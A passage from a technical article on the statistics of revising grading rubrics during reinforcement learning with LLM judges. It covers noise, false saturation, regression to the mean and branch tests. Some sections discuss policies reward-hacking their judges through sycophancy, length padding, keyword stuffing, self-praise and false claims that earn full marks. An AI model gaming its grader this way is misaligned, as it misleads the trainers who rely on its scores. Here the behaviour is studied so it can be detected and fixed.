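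Clusters also bring back the small-sample problem, because the reliability of the clustered formula depends mainly on the number of sources. The 596 prompts come from only 93 sources. For the medicine policy, each drug is a cluster, so a trainer who can add 100 prompts would do better to cover new drugs than to add questions about the old ones.

### What to buy with a larger budget

The calculation below uses Zhu and colleagues' figures for Qwen 2.5 7B to compare three ways to triple the amount of judging. It assumes one fixed judge, so differences in strictness between judges do not affect the results. The last column also assumes that the two checkpoints' true scores have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts and that their other noise is independent. The standard errors are in marks on the 1–10 scale.

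| Design | Judge calls per checkpoint | SE of one score | SE of a paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 prompts, one response, one call | 80 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 240 prompts, one response, one call | 240 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 80 prompts, three responses, one call each | 240 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 80 prompts, one response, three calls | 240 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Adding prompts helps most in both columns, and under the formula it is always best to spread a fixed number of judged responses over as many prompts as possible. But prompts may be expensive, particularly if a physician has to write criteria for each one. For a paired difference, three responses per prompt do almost as well as three times as many prompts with one response each. For a single score, extra responses soon stop helping, because the variation between prompts in this example is already about as large as the noise of one response. For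 a paired difference, the noise falls to the level of the variation between prompts only at about 11 responses per prompt.

Extra judge calls on the same response help least here, and the table overstates their benefit. Part of the remainder in Zhu and colleagues' figures is a judge's stable reaction to particular answers, which the same judge would repeat on every call. Repeated calls make most sense when the judge scores the same response inconsistently and each response takes a lot of work to produce, such as a long session with tools.

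Lowering the judge's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model samples its output, may achieve much of this without extra computation. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, the chosen temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated marks, depending on the judge. A consistent judge can still be wrong, however, and the study warns that "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

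Miller advises against lowering the policy's own temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under test and can make scores vary more between prompts. In one of his examples, setting the temperature to zero triples the smallest variance that averaging repeated answers to each prompt could reach.

If the trainer doubts a single judge, Zhu and colleagues suggest sharing the prompts among several judges in rotation, which cancels their average differences in strictness without adding calls. Sending each prompt to the same judge at every checkpoint keeps differences between judges out of the paired comparisons. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors that ignored the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions were 53–70% too small in two applications. Messing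 also found that a small pilot can show where extra calls will help most, and that using one to allocate the same budget roughly halved the error on one benchmark.

Averaging results over checkpoints that the trainer has already evaluated can also make a comparison more precise, without new evaluations. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 software problems. With one answer per problem, the gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. However, averaging makes it harder to see when performance changed, because a rubric change partway through the five checkpoints affects only some of them.

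### What repeated evaluations leave out

Many papers measure noise by evaluating one trained model several times. Wu and colleagues evaluated each final AMARIS checkpoint five times and report standard deviations from 0.23 points on InfoBench, a test of instruction following, to 1.48 points on a creative writing benchmark. These figures include randomness in the responses and, where a model grades them, in the grading. They do not include variation from the choice of prompts or the training seed, because all five evaluations of a checkpoint used the same prompts and the same trained policy.

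Even this partial measure makes some of the paper's smaller comparisons doubtful. Wu and colleagues trained one policy with a rubric that changed during training and another with the final version of that rubric from the start. The policy trained with the changing rubric scored up to 0.4 points higher on six of seven benchmarks and tied on the other. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, its lead was 0.3 points, while repeated evaluations of an AMARIS checkpoint had an SD of 0.95. The consistent direction of the results is mild evidence for the changing rubric, but benchmarks in the same domain share a training run, so they aren't independent trials.

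The held-out curve has a similar limitation. Its variation from one evaluation to the next reflects noise in the responses and the judging, but Wang points out that a curve that reuses the same questions can't show how much the scores would differ on other questions. The score can therefore be imprecise even when the curve is smooth.

*WinDOM* (2026) isolates training variation by training a model three times, with a different seed each time, to locate items on a computer screen. All three runs started from the same checkpoint, and the evaluation involved no randomness. Accuracy still varied between the runs by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the error bar people usually quote.

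Variation of this size can obscure many published gains. For the answer-shortening method in *QLPO* (2026), the SD across three seeds was 0.4 to 0.7 points, while its accuracy differed from that of standard GRPO by 0.3 to 0.4 points. *QLPO* therefore treats the accuracy difference as small relative to the noise and bases its argument for the method on answers that were 27% and 49% shorter. The agents in *DAGent* (2026) had SDs of up to 1.6 points, but the better of two training methods scored higher on every seed.

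*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows how misleading one seed can be. The paper compares a modified form of GRPO with the original on competition mathematics. In first-attempt accuracy, the new method led by 1.0 point with seed 42, the one used for the main experiment, but trailed by 0.1 with seed 7 and by 0.5 with seed 123. When each model had 256 attempts, the new method led with all three seeds.

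Using the same seeds for both methods sometimes makes the difference between them less noisy, as using the same prompts does. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), each method's average score had an SD of 0.40 to 0.60 points across three seeds, but the gain of one method over the other stayed between 1.9 and 2.4 points on every seed. If the two methods' scores had varied independently, the gain should have had an SD of 0.6 to 0.8, but it was below 0.3. Sharing seeds did not help in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, where the first-attempt gains varied more than independent runs would suggest. Three seeds are too few to explain why the two results differ.

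None of these studies used a changing rubric, which could add variation of its own. If two runs begin to differ by chance, the reviser will receive different responses from each and may then write different criteria for them.

One training run is enough to decide whether its step-150 checkpoint is better than its step-100 checkpoint, because both policies already exist and the only uncertainty is in measuring them. A claim that a rubric change would help again in another run requires several runs with each rubric. If scores have an SD of 0.5 points across seeds and the runs are independent, detecting a difference of 1 point with 80% probability takes at least four runs per rubric, and detecting half a point takes about 16. More prompts, responses or judge calls can't reduce the number of runs needed, because they make the measurement of each run more precise but don't reduce the variation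 between runs.

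## Why one training batch rarely justifies a rubric change

Most rubric revisers, whether people or models, work from training batches because a new scored batch of rollouts arrives at every step, while a held-out score arrives only every ten steps or so. Suppose a batch for the medicine policy holds 32 rollouts, four for each of eight prompts. The reviser sees how many rollouts meet each criterion, how widely the scores differ within each group, and usually a language model's list of recurring failures in the answers. Any of these can suggest a problem that doesn't exist.

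### Criteria that only look saturated

Suppose the policy has a 90% chance of including an overdose warning each time it answers a certain prompt. The chance that all $G$ rollouts in a group include it is $0.9^G$, which is 66% for a group of four and 43% for a group of eight. A reviser that retires a criterion as soon as a whole group meets it would probably retire this one after one group of four, even though one answer in ten still lacks the warning.

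An exact 95% interval gives the range of true pass rates reasonably compatible with an observed count, and it is very wide for groups this small. Four passes out of four are compatible with any true rate from 40% to 100%, and eight out of eight with any rate from 63% to 100%. Rejecting a true rate of 90% at the 5% level would take 29 passes in a row.

This arithmetic applies to one prompt. Across a batch, a 90% pass rate could also mean that the policy always gives the warning on nine prompts in ten and never on the tenth. Nine groups in ten would then be truly saturated. The pass rate is the same in both cases, so the reviser has to sample the same prompts again to tell them apart.

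*RARE* measured how often a smaller group of scripts would have made criteria look saturated when they were not. It took 3,336 occasions on which its system had replaced saturated criteria, scored the same eight scripts on the new criteria, and drew random subsets of those scores. A subset showed false saturation if every script in it had full marks but at least one of the eight did not. The false saturation rate was 13.2% with four scripts and 4.73% with six.

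These rates are much lower than 66% and 43%, partly because the researchers treated the results from eight scripts as the correct answer. If all eight passed a criterion by luck, the check counted it as truly saturated. The reviser had also written the new criteria to expose differences among those same scripts, so several scripts often lost marks. If one of the eight falls short, a random sample of four leaves it out half the time, but if three fall short, the sample leaves out all three only 7% of the time.

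Another experiment in *RARE* examined 940 occasions in the first pass through the data when all eight scripts for a prompt got full marks on criteria that the system then replaced. At the end of that pass, the researchers sampled eight new scripts for each prompt and scored them on the old criteria. All eight got full marks in only 56.0% of cases.

The policy no longer earned reward for those criteria, so it could have become worse at meeting them. But the share rose to 66.3% by the end of training, still without that reward, so luck in the original groups is a more likely explanation than forgetting. The mistake probably did little harm to the scripts, since 86.6% of the new ones still got full marks on the old criteria. For a model trained on medicine, a similar figure for overdose warnings would be too low.

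### Score spread can come from noise

A reviser who favours criteria with more spread, because saturated ones have none, may keep vague criteria over clear ones. For a criterion that the judge marks as met or not met, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the pass rate. It is largest, at 0.5, when half the answers pass. A criterion so vague that the judge in effect tosses a coin therefore has a spread of 0.5, while a clear criterion that 80% of answers meet has a spread of 0.4. A rule that keeps the criteria with the largest spread, like the one in DR Tulu, would favour the vague criterion.

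Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built HarnessRL, which revises the rubric during training and adjusts the policy's prompts and hints. For comparison, they ran ordinary GRPO with fixed rubrics and measured how often differences in reward matched differences in quality, using a stronger judge to compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. The rubric reward provided no usable contrast for 27.6% of the pairs. For another 34.0%, it separated the responses but did not reliably follow quality, and in 19.8% of all pairs it ranked the worse response higher. The stronger judge's rankings agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 240 groups.

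They also measured how much rewards vary when nothing has changed, by sampling independent groups of eight responses to the same prompt from the same policy and scoring them under the same rubric. The 95th percentile of the variation in average reward was 10.2 points out of 100. When they graded one group repeatedly, the 95th percentile was 3.1 points. An 8-point drop in a prompt's average reward between two visits therefore gives the reviser no reason to look for a cause.

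### A flaw that seems to double

In an invented example, a model reads a batch of 32 rollouts and reports that three of them send the user to a pharmacist instead of answering the question. In the next batch, it finds six. The reviser concludes that the flaw is spreading and adds a penalty for it to the rubric.

| | Flawed rollouts | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 3 of 32 | 9.4% | 2.0% to 25.0% |
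| Second batch | 6 of 32 | 18.8% | 7.2% to 36.4% |

The intervals overlap widely, but two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so it is safer to compare the rates directly. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would split the nine flawed rollouts six to three, or more unevenly, 47% of the time, so the observed doubling is compatible with no change. With three flawed rollouts in the first batch, the second would need at least 11 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If the true rate had doubled from 9.4% to 18.8%, the trainer would need about 215 rollouts in each batch to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

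All these figures assume that the rollouts are independent, but rollouts to the same prompt often share a flaw. If the correlation within a group of four is 0.5, correcting for clustering reduces 32 rollouts to the equivalent of about 13 independent ones. Three extra refusals may have occurred only because the second batch happened to include a question about a dangerous drug interaction.

Larger batches help when all prompts share one rubric. In batches of 256 rollouts, a rise from 24 flawed answers to 48 would be about 3.1 standard errors if the rollouts were independent, or 1.9 if they came in groups of four with the same correlation of 0.5 within each group. A big enough shift in a large batch can therefore justify changing the shared rubric. But when each prompt has its own rubric, as in one version of AMARIS, a larger batch only adds prompts, and the evidence for each rubric still comes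 from a single group of rollouts.

The counts also depend on the model that labels the failures. Wang and colleagues asked three annotators to check 200 labels from HarnessRL, 50 of each kind. The annotators upheld 98% of the labels for saturated criteria, but only 86% of those for criteria that rewarded superficial features. The second kind of label is the main reason to rewrite a criterion in that system, and the labelling model made these errors even though it had access to the prompt's earlier results.

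### With many criteria, something always looks wrong

AMARIS had an average of about 23 active criteria. Suppose a reviser tests each one for a change since the last batch, at the 5% level, when nothing has really changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{23} \approx 0.69$$

The expected number of false alarms is 1.15 per step, or 460 over a 400-step run. Real criteria overlap, so their false alarms tend to occur in the same steps. This makes steps with at least one alarm less common but doesn't reduce the average number of alarms. AMARIS does not run formal tests, so its real false-alarm rate could be higher or lower.

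A trainer can keep the overall risk at 5% by dividing that level by the number of criteria, which gives about 0.2% for each test. In the invented example, the number of flawed rollouts would have to rise from 3 to 15 before the change counted as significant. At that level, a batch of 32 can reveal little besides a sudden collapse.

The same problem arises when the reviser reads the results without a formal test, particularly if the reviser always looks for the worst result. AMARIS prompts its summarising model to identify the weakest criterion at every step. Suppose that 23 independent criteria all have a true pass rate of 80%. In a batch of 32 unrelated rollouts, the lowest observed pass rate will be about 66% on average, so the model will label one criterion as weak even though all 23 are equally good.

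### Why a change after a bad batch seems to work

Suppose the reviser doubles the weight of the criterion with the 66% pass rate. Its true pass rate was 80% all along, so its expected pass rate in the next batch is 80%. The change appears to have raised the pass rate by 14 points, but the same rise would be expected without it.

An extreme result is usually due partly to chance, and the chance part is unlikely to repeat, so the next measurement tends to be closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Anyone who changes a rubric because of a bad batch, and then uses that batch as the "before" figure, will tend to see an improvement even if the change had no effect.

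The same thing happens after unusually good results. Some of the groups that got full marks in *RARE* had probably been lucky, which would help explain why the new groups did worse. Luck may also have affected the results for the replacement criteria. In 72.0% of the 940 cases, they separated the scripts the reviser had written them for, but they separated eight new scripts in only 52.6% of cases at the end of the first pass and 43.0% at the end of training. Some of this fall is real learning, because the policy was earning reward on the new criteria. The rest may be regression, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

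When a rubric reviser keeps a memory of past changes, mistaking noise for improvement can affect later revisions too. In one published AMARIS case, the system retrieved a note that an earlier change had improved explanations without hurting correctness. That improvement may have been real, but if the explanations only looked better because the previous batch was unusually bad, the note is wrong, and the system may rely on it again whenever it finds a similar problem.

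A trainer can avoid the error by sampling new rollouts after deciding on a change but before applying it, and using their score as the "before" figure. If two criteria look equally weak, the trainer can also pick one at random to change and leave the other alone. If both recover, that suggests the change did little. One such pair is very weak evidence, but a long run will provide many.

### What happened when revisers used more evidence

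AMARIS offers some evidence that a reviser reverses fewer of its own edits when it looks beyond the current batch. Wu and colleagues counted reversals within eight steps of an edit, including deleting or merging a recently changed criterion, or moving its weight by at least 0.5 in the opposite direction. Over three runs, reversals fell from 118 without memory to 75 with it. The fall was similar in each domain, from 44 to 27 in science, 39 to 26 in medicine and 35 to 22 in instruction following.

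This is a 36% reduction, and its consistency across domains makes chance an unlikely explanation. But a reversal isn't always a mistake, because a penalty may have fixed the problem it targeted within eight steps. Wu and colleagues also report the total number of edits only for the version with memory, so fewer edits overall could explain some of the reduction.

HarnessRL uses a different definition, the share of accepted rubric changes that undo an earlier change to the same criterion within the prompt's previous two appearances. At the end of training, the share was 1.6% for the full system, which remembers past changes and measures the effect of each main change before accepting it. Without either safeguard, it was 22.3%. With memory alone, it rose from 6.8% in the first 100 steps to 14.1% in the last, so memory helped but did not stop the system from repeating mistakes.

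Fewer reversals also came with better policies. Wu and colleagues compared training with a fixed rubric to training with one revised at every step without memory. Policies trained with the revised rubric scored only 0.1 to 0.3 points higher on the seven benchmarks. With memory, the gain over the fixed rubric was between 1.0 and 3.2 points. Each version was trained only once, but Wang and colleagues report a similar result using three seeds. Without memory or measurement, HarnessRL averaged 44.1 on benchmarks outside its training data, compared with 43.9 for ordinary GRPO and 49.8 for the full system.

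In two separate projects, a system that reacted only to current evidence did hardly better than no revision. This supports caution more strongly than the reversal counts do, although it does not isolate the effect of sample size. A memory gives the reviser more data, but also a record of which fixes have already failed. HarnessRL also changes the choice of prompts and the hints, not just the rubric.

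Wu and colleagues also varied how often AMARIS revised its rubric, which comes closer to testing whether waiting for more data helps. The last column is the simple average of their seven benchmark scores.

| Revision every | Revisions in 400 steps | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench | WritingBench | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 400 | 41.1 | 35.6 | 60.4 | 54.8 |
| 2 steps | 200 | 41.3 | 35.7 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
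| 4 steps | 100 | 41.0 | 35.5 | 60.0 | 54.6 |
| 6 steps | about 67 | 40.6 | 35.2 | 59.1 | 54.2 |
| 8 steps | 50 | 40.9 | 35.3 | 59.7 | 54.6 |

Revising the rubric every two steps instead of every step raised scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points on six benchmarks and lowered them by 0.9 on WritingBench, a test of writing quality, so the average did not change. All seven differences are smaller than one standard deviation of repeated evaluations of the every-step checkpoint. Wu and colleagues attribute the small gains to two batches giving a more reliable diagnosis than one. That is plausible, but the differences are too small to prove it.

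The AMARIS paper attributes the lower scores at four- and six-step revision intervals to missed shifts in the policy's behaviour. Yet the scores partly recovered at eight steps, where the system should have missed even more. With one training run per interval, the whole pattern may be noise. The more useful result for a trainer is that frequent revision seems to matter little. At eight-step intervals, AMARIS made an eighth as many revisions as it did when revising at every step, and its average score fell by about 0.1 points.

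### Rules that slow the reviser down

In one version of *RARE*, all prompts for one type of video share a rubric. The system can propose a change to that rubric only when it has data from at least 12 distinct prompts. It collects groups from the last three steps, keeps one group per prompt, and ignores groups with fewer than four valid rollouts.

The system selects 12 to 16 groups, including some with high and some with low average rewards, and picks the script in each group whose reward is closest to the group's median. The reviser reads these scripts with their scores and proposes a new rubric. The judge scores the same scripts again under the new rubric. The system accepts the new rubric only if the scripts receive at least two different rewards and their average reward changes by no more than 0.35 on a 0-to-1 scale.

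Requiring 12 prompts prevents someone from changing a rubric that applies to hundreds of prompts because of one unusual case. But 12 prompts can miss rare problems. A flaw that shows up on one prompt in ten would be absent from all 12 about 28% of the time. The acceptance tests are also lenient. If 15 scripts get the same reward and one gets a different reward, the new rubric passes the first test. In the earlier medicine example, replacing the length criterion with a harder one lowered the average reward by 0.27, which would pass the second test. The new rubric is also tested on scripts the reviser has already read, so some of the apparent improvement may not carry over to new scripts.

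The rule adds little computation, though. Rewriting and rescoring added 255 calls to the 85,504 judge calls needed anyway, an increase of 0.3%. Changing the separate rubric for each prompt whenever its criteria saturated added 7.8%. The shared rubrics changed only five times in each run, at even intervals of roughly 16 to 22 steps, so each change had time to take effect before the next.

A rubric change needs time to show its effect. In the short *RARE* test of a single revision, the new rubric's average lead over the old one grew from 0.12 points after five steps to 0.79 after 20. A trainer who judged the revision after five steps could easily have dismissed it.

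Each of these safeguards has a cost, and the best settings depend on the size of the batches.

| Safeguard | Error it makes less likely | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pool at least three steps | Reacting to one unusual batch | The policy changes within the window, so older rollouts may show flaws it has already lost |
| Require at least 12 distinct prompts | Changing a shared rubric because of one odd prompt | Rare but real failures may go unnoticed |
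| Score the same rollouts under both rubrics | Mistaking variation between rollouts for an effect of the change | Extra judge calls; no information about what the policy will learn |
| Wait 10 to 20 steps after a change | Crediting or reversing it too early | A bad change stays in force for longer |
| Keep the rubric unless the evidence meets a fixed standard | Acting on false alarms | Small faults can persist |

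Pooling three batches narrows an interval by about 40%. With 32 rollouts per batch, the medicine trainer would need to pool about seven batches on each side of a comparison to detect the doubling in the earlier example.

Waiting for more evidence takes longer when every prompt has its own rubric. HarnessRL draws 512 of its 8,600 training prompts at each step, so with equal sampling a given prompt returns about once every 17 steps. In *RARE*, a prompt returns once per pass through the data, about every 47 to 66 steps. Sampling more responses to that prompt immediately would avoid the wait.

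HarnessRL uses both approaches. If no rollout meets a criterion now but one did on an earlier visit, the system treats the failure as noise. When a prompt looks saturated, the system trains on it less often only if the previous record contains the same diagnosis. Before rewriting a criterion that rewards superficial features, it grades the same rollouts under the new rubric and rejects the change unless the average reward falls by at least 3.1 points, its measured level of grading noise. When no proposal has enough support, it changes nothing. The full system used 1.6 times as many machine hours per step as ordinary GRPO, but fewer in total, because it reached its best score on outside benchmarks at step 250, while GRPO reached its own best at step 475.

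The default of leaving the rubric alone works best when software enforces it. The AMARIS reviser kept editing even in its maintenance steps, so a program that rejects edits during the waiting period would be more reliable than telling a model not to make them.

### When waiting does more harm

The main argument against these rules is that a trick that fools the judge can spread while the trainer gathers evidence. Suppose 9.4% of answers contain such a trick, and training doubles its odds every five steps. It would appear in about 14% of answers after three steps, 29% after ten, and 62% after 20. At this assumed rate, a three-step delay does little damage, but a fixed 20-step wait could let the trick spread to most answers.

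The trainer can check whether the behaviour is likely to spread by looking at the advantages of the rollouts that contain it. If they are mostly positive, training is reinforcing the behaviour, and if they are mostly negative, training is already suppressing it and a new penalty may be unnecessary. Advantages from a few rollouts are noisy, so it also helps to grade the same answers with and without the suspected trick. If removing a sentence of self-praise alone lowers the reward, the grader is rewarding that sentence.

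Such a test can justify fast action after a single rollout, because the trainer can fix a fault without knowing how often the policy exploits it. One answer that earns full marks for a false claim is enough to show that the rubric or the judge has a fault. Repeating the grading a few times guards against a random error by the judge.

Exploits also differ in how long they last. In AMARIS, exaggerated length was the main problem in 31 of the 240 step summaries from the first 80 steps of the three runs, but in 4 of the 240 from the last 80. Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, fell from 17 to 1. Keyword stuffing fell from 12 to 4 by the middle of training, then rose to 6 and ended at 5. Wu and colleagues suggest that it can return in new forms, but a rise from 4 to 6 is too small to show this.

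Speed also matters when a flaw could hurt someone. If the medicine policy tells a user to double a dose, the trainer should pause the run immediately rather than wait for 12 prompts or another three batches. Pausing keeps the behaviour from spreading while the trainer samples a few hundred more answers from the paused checkpoint, across many drugs, before deciding how to rewrite the rubric. If the flaw has already spread, the trainer can restart from an earlier checkpoint where it is less common.

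## Testing whether one rubric change helps

Fan and Yoon's results suggest that a rubric change can make the judge's marks more accurate without improving the policy. They used the finished rubric from an earlier MetaRubric run to train a fresh copy of a model from the first step. It scored 9.04 for accuracy on HealthBench-Hard, the difficult part of HealthBench, compared with 10.56 for ordinary GRPO with an unchanging rubric. An image-reading model trained the same way scored 21.78 on MMOral-OPG, a set of questions about dental X-rays, compared with 23.18 for ordinary GRPO. Both policies scored lower even though every rewording had passed the held-out grading test described earlier. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each figure comes from one training run. MetaRubric also changes the weights of criteria, and those changes never had to pass the test.

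A rising held-out score doesn't by itself show that a rubric change helped, because the model might have improved anyway. The trainer also needs to know what the score would have been under the old rubric.

A trainer can regrade saved answers under both rubrics, train briefly with each rubric from the same checkpoint, or do full training runs. These tests measure different things and take anywhere from a few judge calls to several days of computing.

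### Regrading the same answers

*RubricWorld* improves the instructions a language model follows when it grades student work. The model grades the same set of answers, which people have already scored, before and after each edit to the instructions. The model doesn't change, so comparing the two sets of marks shows which moved closer to the human scores and which moved further away.

An essay score from 1 to 6 amounts to five yes-or-no decisions: whether the essay deserves more than 1, more than 2, and so on up to more than 5. For each decision, the paper defines a correction rate $C$ and a degradation rate $D$:

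$$C = \frac{\text{wrong decisions that the edit puts right}}{\text{all decisions that were wrong before}} \qquad D = \frac{\text{right decisions that the edit makes wrong}}{\text{all decisions that were right before}}$$

In the paper's example, an edit fixes 6 of 20 wrong decisions and breaks 2 of 80 right ones, so the correction rate $C$ is 0.30 and the degradation rate $D$ is 0.025. The number of right decisions rises from 80 to 84. Another edit might fix 16 of the 20 and break 12 of the 80. It would also end at 84, but $C$ would be 0.80 and $D$ would be 0.15. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these edits, even though the second takes credit away from 12 answers that deserved it.

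*RubricWorld* accepts an edit only if the lower confidence bound on the correction rate is at least 0.80 and the upper bound on the degradation rate is at most 0.08. Each round, the test relies on fresh answers that were not used to write or choose the edit.

No edit can pass this test on a very small sample. Suppose the trainer checks a single decision and accepts a 5% chance in total that either bound is wrong. Each bound then gets an error probability of 0.025. In the best case, the edit corrects all $n$ wrong decisions. The lower bound $L$ is the true correction rate at which such a perfect result would have a probability of only 0.025, so $L^n = 0.025$. For $L$ to reach 0.80,

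$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.025}{\ln 0.80} \approx 16.5$$

so the sample needs at least 17 wrong decisions. Similarly, if the edit breaks none of $m$ right decisions, the upper bound $U$ satisfies $(1-U)^m = 0.025$. For $U$ to be no higher than 0.08,

$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.025}{\ln 0.92} \approx 44.2$$

so the sample needs at least 45 right decisions.

The trainer needs 26 wrong decisions instead of 17 if the edit leaves one error uncorrected, and 68 right ones instead of 45 if it breaks one right decision. Errors may also be scarce. A grader that gets a fifth of its decisions wrong makes 17 errors in about 85 answers, so the trainer would need more than the minimum of 62 answers even to test a perfect edit. Checking all five decisions on the essay scale splits the 5% over six bounds, which raises the minimums to 22 wrong decisions and 58 right ones.

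The edit that fixed 6 of 20 errors would fail clearly on correction, with a lower bound of 0.12. It also broke 2 of 80 decisions, which gives an upper bound of 0.087, so it would fail narrowly on degradation.

### What the grading test achieved

*RubricWorld* tested the method on three collections of student and teacher answers with three grading models. The method had the best result in 20 of 27 comparisons. The largest gains were on ASAP2.0, a set of student essays. GPT-5 mini exactly matched the human score on 18.2% of the essays with the original rubric and 46.7% with the revised one. The best rival method reached 24.1%.

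These gains are hard to reconcile with the acceptance rule. On the same essays, the edits the system chose to test corrected an average of only 16.2% of the errors they targeted and made 2.5% of right decisions wrong, so at most about one edit in five can have corrected 80% or more. The main experiment had five rounds with at most one tested edit in each, so perhaps one edit per run could have passed. The paper doesn't report how many did. A trainer who copies these limits will probably reject nearly every edit, and may prefer to lower the correction requirement but keep the limit on damage.

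An ablation (an experiment repeated with one part removed or replaced) compared three ways of accepting edits to the essay rubric. It measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and equals 100 when agreement is perfect.

| Basis for accepting an edit | Agreement with human scores | Right decisions broken |
|---|---|---|
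| Predicted effect only | 41.2 | 14.2% |
| Observed effect, without confidence bounds | 46.0 | 7.8% |
| Confidence bounds on the observed effect | 45.1 | 3.2% |

Measuring an edit's effect before accepting it helped with both damage and agreement. Adding confidence bounds more than halved the damage. Agreement fell by 0.9 points, but its standard deviation between seeds was 1.6, so the drop may not be real.

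A grading result also applies only to the rubric used in the test. In an example from the paper, one edit raised accuracy from 27.4% to 33.6% when it followed edit A, but lowered it from 28.6% to 25.4% when it followed edit B. After edit A, it corrected 41 answers and made 10 right answers wrong. After edit B, it corrected 7 and made 23 wrong. A trainer who approves several edits separately should therefore test the combined rubric before training with it.

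### Why better marks may not train a better policy

*RubricWorld* doesn't train a policy on its rubrics, and an edit can make marks more accurate without helping a policy learn. GRPO learns from differences in reward between rollouts in a group. Suppose four rollouts each deserve 1 mark for clarity, the old rubric gives each 2, and an edit lowers all four to 1. The correction rate is 100%, but the criterion still doesn't separate the rollouts, so the policy learns nothing from it before or after the edit. An edit may also fail to help if it corrects marks for a kind of answer the policy no longer writes, or adds a requirement that no rollout meets yet.

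For a training rubric, it is more useful to test whether the marks put rollouts in the right order. People or a reference judge compare pairs of rollouts from the same prompt. The trainer then counts how many wrongly ordered pairs the change corrects and how many correctly ordered pairs it reverses. These are the correction and degradation rates again, applied to pairs. Pairs from the same prompt aren't independent evidence, so the number of prompts matters more than the number of pairs.

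Wang and colleagues use a comparison in HarnessRL that takes less work and needs no human scores. When their system finds a criterion that rewards superficial features, it keeps the policy fixed and regrades one recorded group of eight rollouts under the proposed rubric. The average reward must fall by more than the noise of repeated grading, but by no more than 28 points out of 100. Any criterion that the edit creates or rewrites must also score some rollouts differently from others. The system requires a fall because such a criterion has been giving undeserved credit, and a rise would not show that the edit helped, since any looser rubric raises the average.

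This comparison can catch an edit that does nothing or overshoots, but it doesn't show whether the rollouts that lost points deserved to. A new criterion that penalised the two best rollouts could pass as easily as one that penalised the two worst. Three annotators checked 200 rubric updates the system had accepted and judged that 82.5% addressed the fault they were meant to fix.

Some evidence suggests that such checks lead to better policies. When Wang and colleagues removed them, the average score on outside benchmarks fell from 49.8 to 45.9, but that ablation also removed the checks on changes to prompt selection and hints. A version of HarnessRL that adapts only the rubric, with both memory and checks, scored 47.2, while AMARIS, which has a memory but no such check, scored 46.5 in the same experiment. The two systems differ in other ways, and a gap of 0.7 points is small when the standard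 deviation between seeds can be nearly one point. Checking rubric changes may account for only a little of HarnessRL's advantage.

### Training two branches from one checkpoint

A branch test directly measures how a rubric change affects the policy. The trainer continues training twice from one checkpoint, once with the old rubric and once with the revised one, and compares the resulting policies on the held-out set. *RARE* includes such a test for the rubrics shared by all prompts of one video type. The researchers branched at the first accepted revision for each type, which came at step 22 for 2D animation, step 18 for 3D and stop-motion animation, and step 16 for live action.

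The two branches for each type started from the same policy and the same optimiser state, the record of past updates that helps determine the next one. They also shared the learning-rate schedule, the random state and the order of training prompts. Each branch trained for 20 steps with its rubric fixed, on 640 prompts and 5,120 scripts. GPT-5.4 scored the policies on the full test set at the start and every five steps, using the twelve fixed metrics.

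The policy trained with the revised rubric finished ahead for all three video types. Its average lead had grown to 0.79 points out of 100 after 20 steps. Additional training alone can't explain this gap, because the branch with the old rubric had the same amount. The two branches also had the same starting ability and training prompts, and differences in either could easily outweigh an effect of this size.

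The new rubric's wins could still be due to luck. The shared random state keeps the branches identical only until their first different update. After that, the policies write different scripts for the same prompts, and small differences can grow. The paper reports one pair of branches per video type, with no repeats or confidence intervals. If the revisions had no effect and each branch were equally likely to finish ahead, the new rubric would still win for all three types one time in eight. A lead of 0.79 is also only about a fifth of a raw point per script on the 24-point scale.

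The full training runs give another reason for caution, because five revisions of the shared rubric gained only 1.08 points in total. If each had added 0.79 points, the total would have been nearly 4. Later revisions may help less, the early lead may shrink as the policy with the old rubric catches up, or the 0.79 may have been partly luck. The three branch tests can't distinguish between these explanations because they all used the first revision and stopped after 20 steps.

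A trainer can measure how much scores differ by chance by adding a third branch with the old rubric and a different random seed. If the two old-rubric branches finish 0.6 points apart, a lead of 0.79 points for the new rubric is weak evidence that it helps. Repeating the whole comparison with new seeds is better. If the lead varies between repeats with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, detecting a true lead of 0.8 points with 80% probability takes about six pairs of branches.

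One branch can be the main run, so each test adds only about 20 steps of training and some held-out evaluations. The full runs in *RARE* lasted between 94 and 132 steps, so each test would add 15% to 21% more training. Testing all five revisions would take about as much training as another full run.

Testing every change this way isn't feasible in a system that revises its rubric constantly. The trainer can instead pick ten changes at random over the run, branch at each, and average the ten leads. The average estimates whether the reviser's changes help in general, though it can't show whether any particular change helped. If the ten leads have independent errors, averaging them cuts the noise by about two thirds.

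### Checking that the policy keeps what it learned

If a change removes a criterion because every rollout meets it, the policy might stop doing what the criterion required. *RARE* examined this risk in the version of its system that gives each prompt its own rubric. The researchers sampled the new scripts described earlier after 940 replacements of saturated criteria, and the training judge scored each script on the old and new criteria together.

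| | End of first pass | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score on the old criteria (maximum 1) | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| Scripts with full marks on the old criteria | 86.6% | 90.4% |
| Mean score on the new criteria (maximum 1) | 0.906 | 0.931 |

Scores on the old criteria rose for all three video types, even though those criteria no longer counted towards the reward. The weakest results were for 2D animation, where 88.1% of scripts had full marks on these criteria at the end. The policy therefore doesn't seem to have lost old skills while learning new ones.

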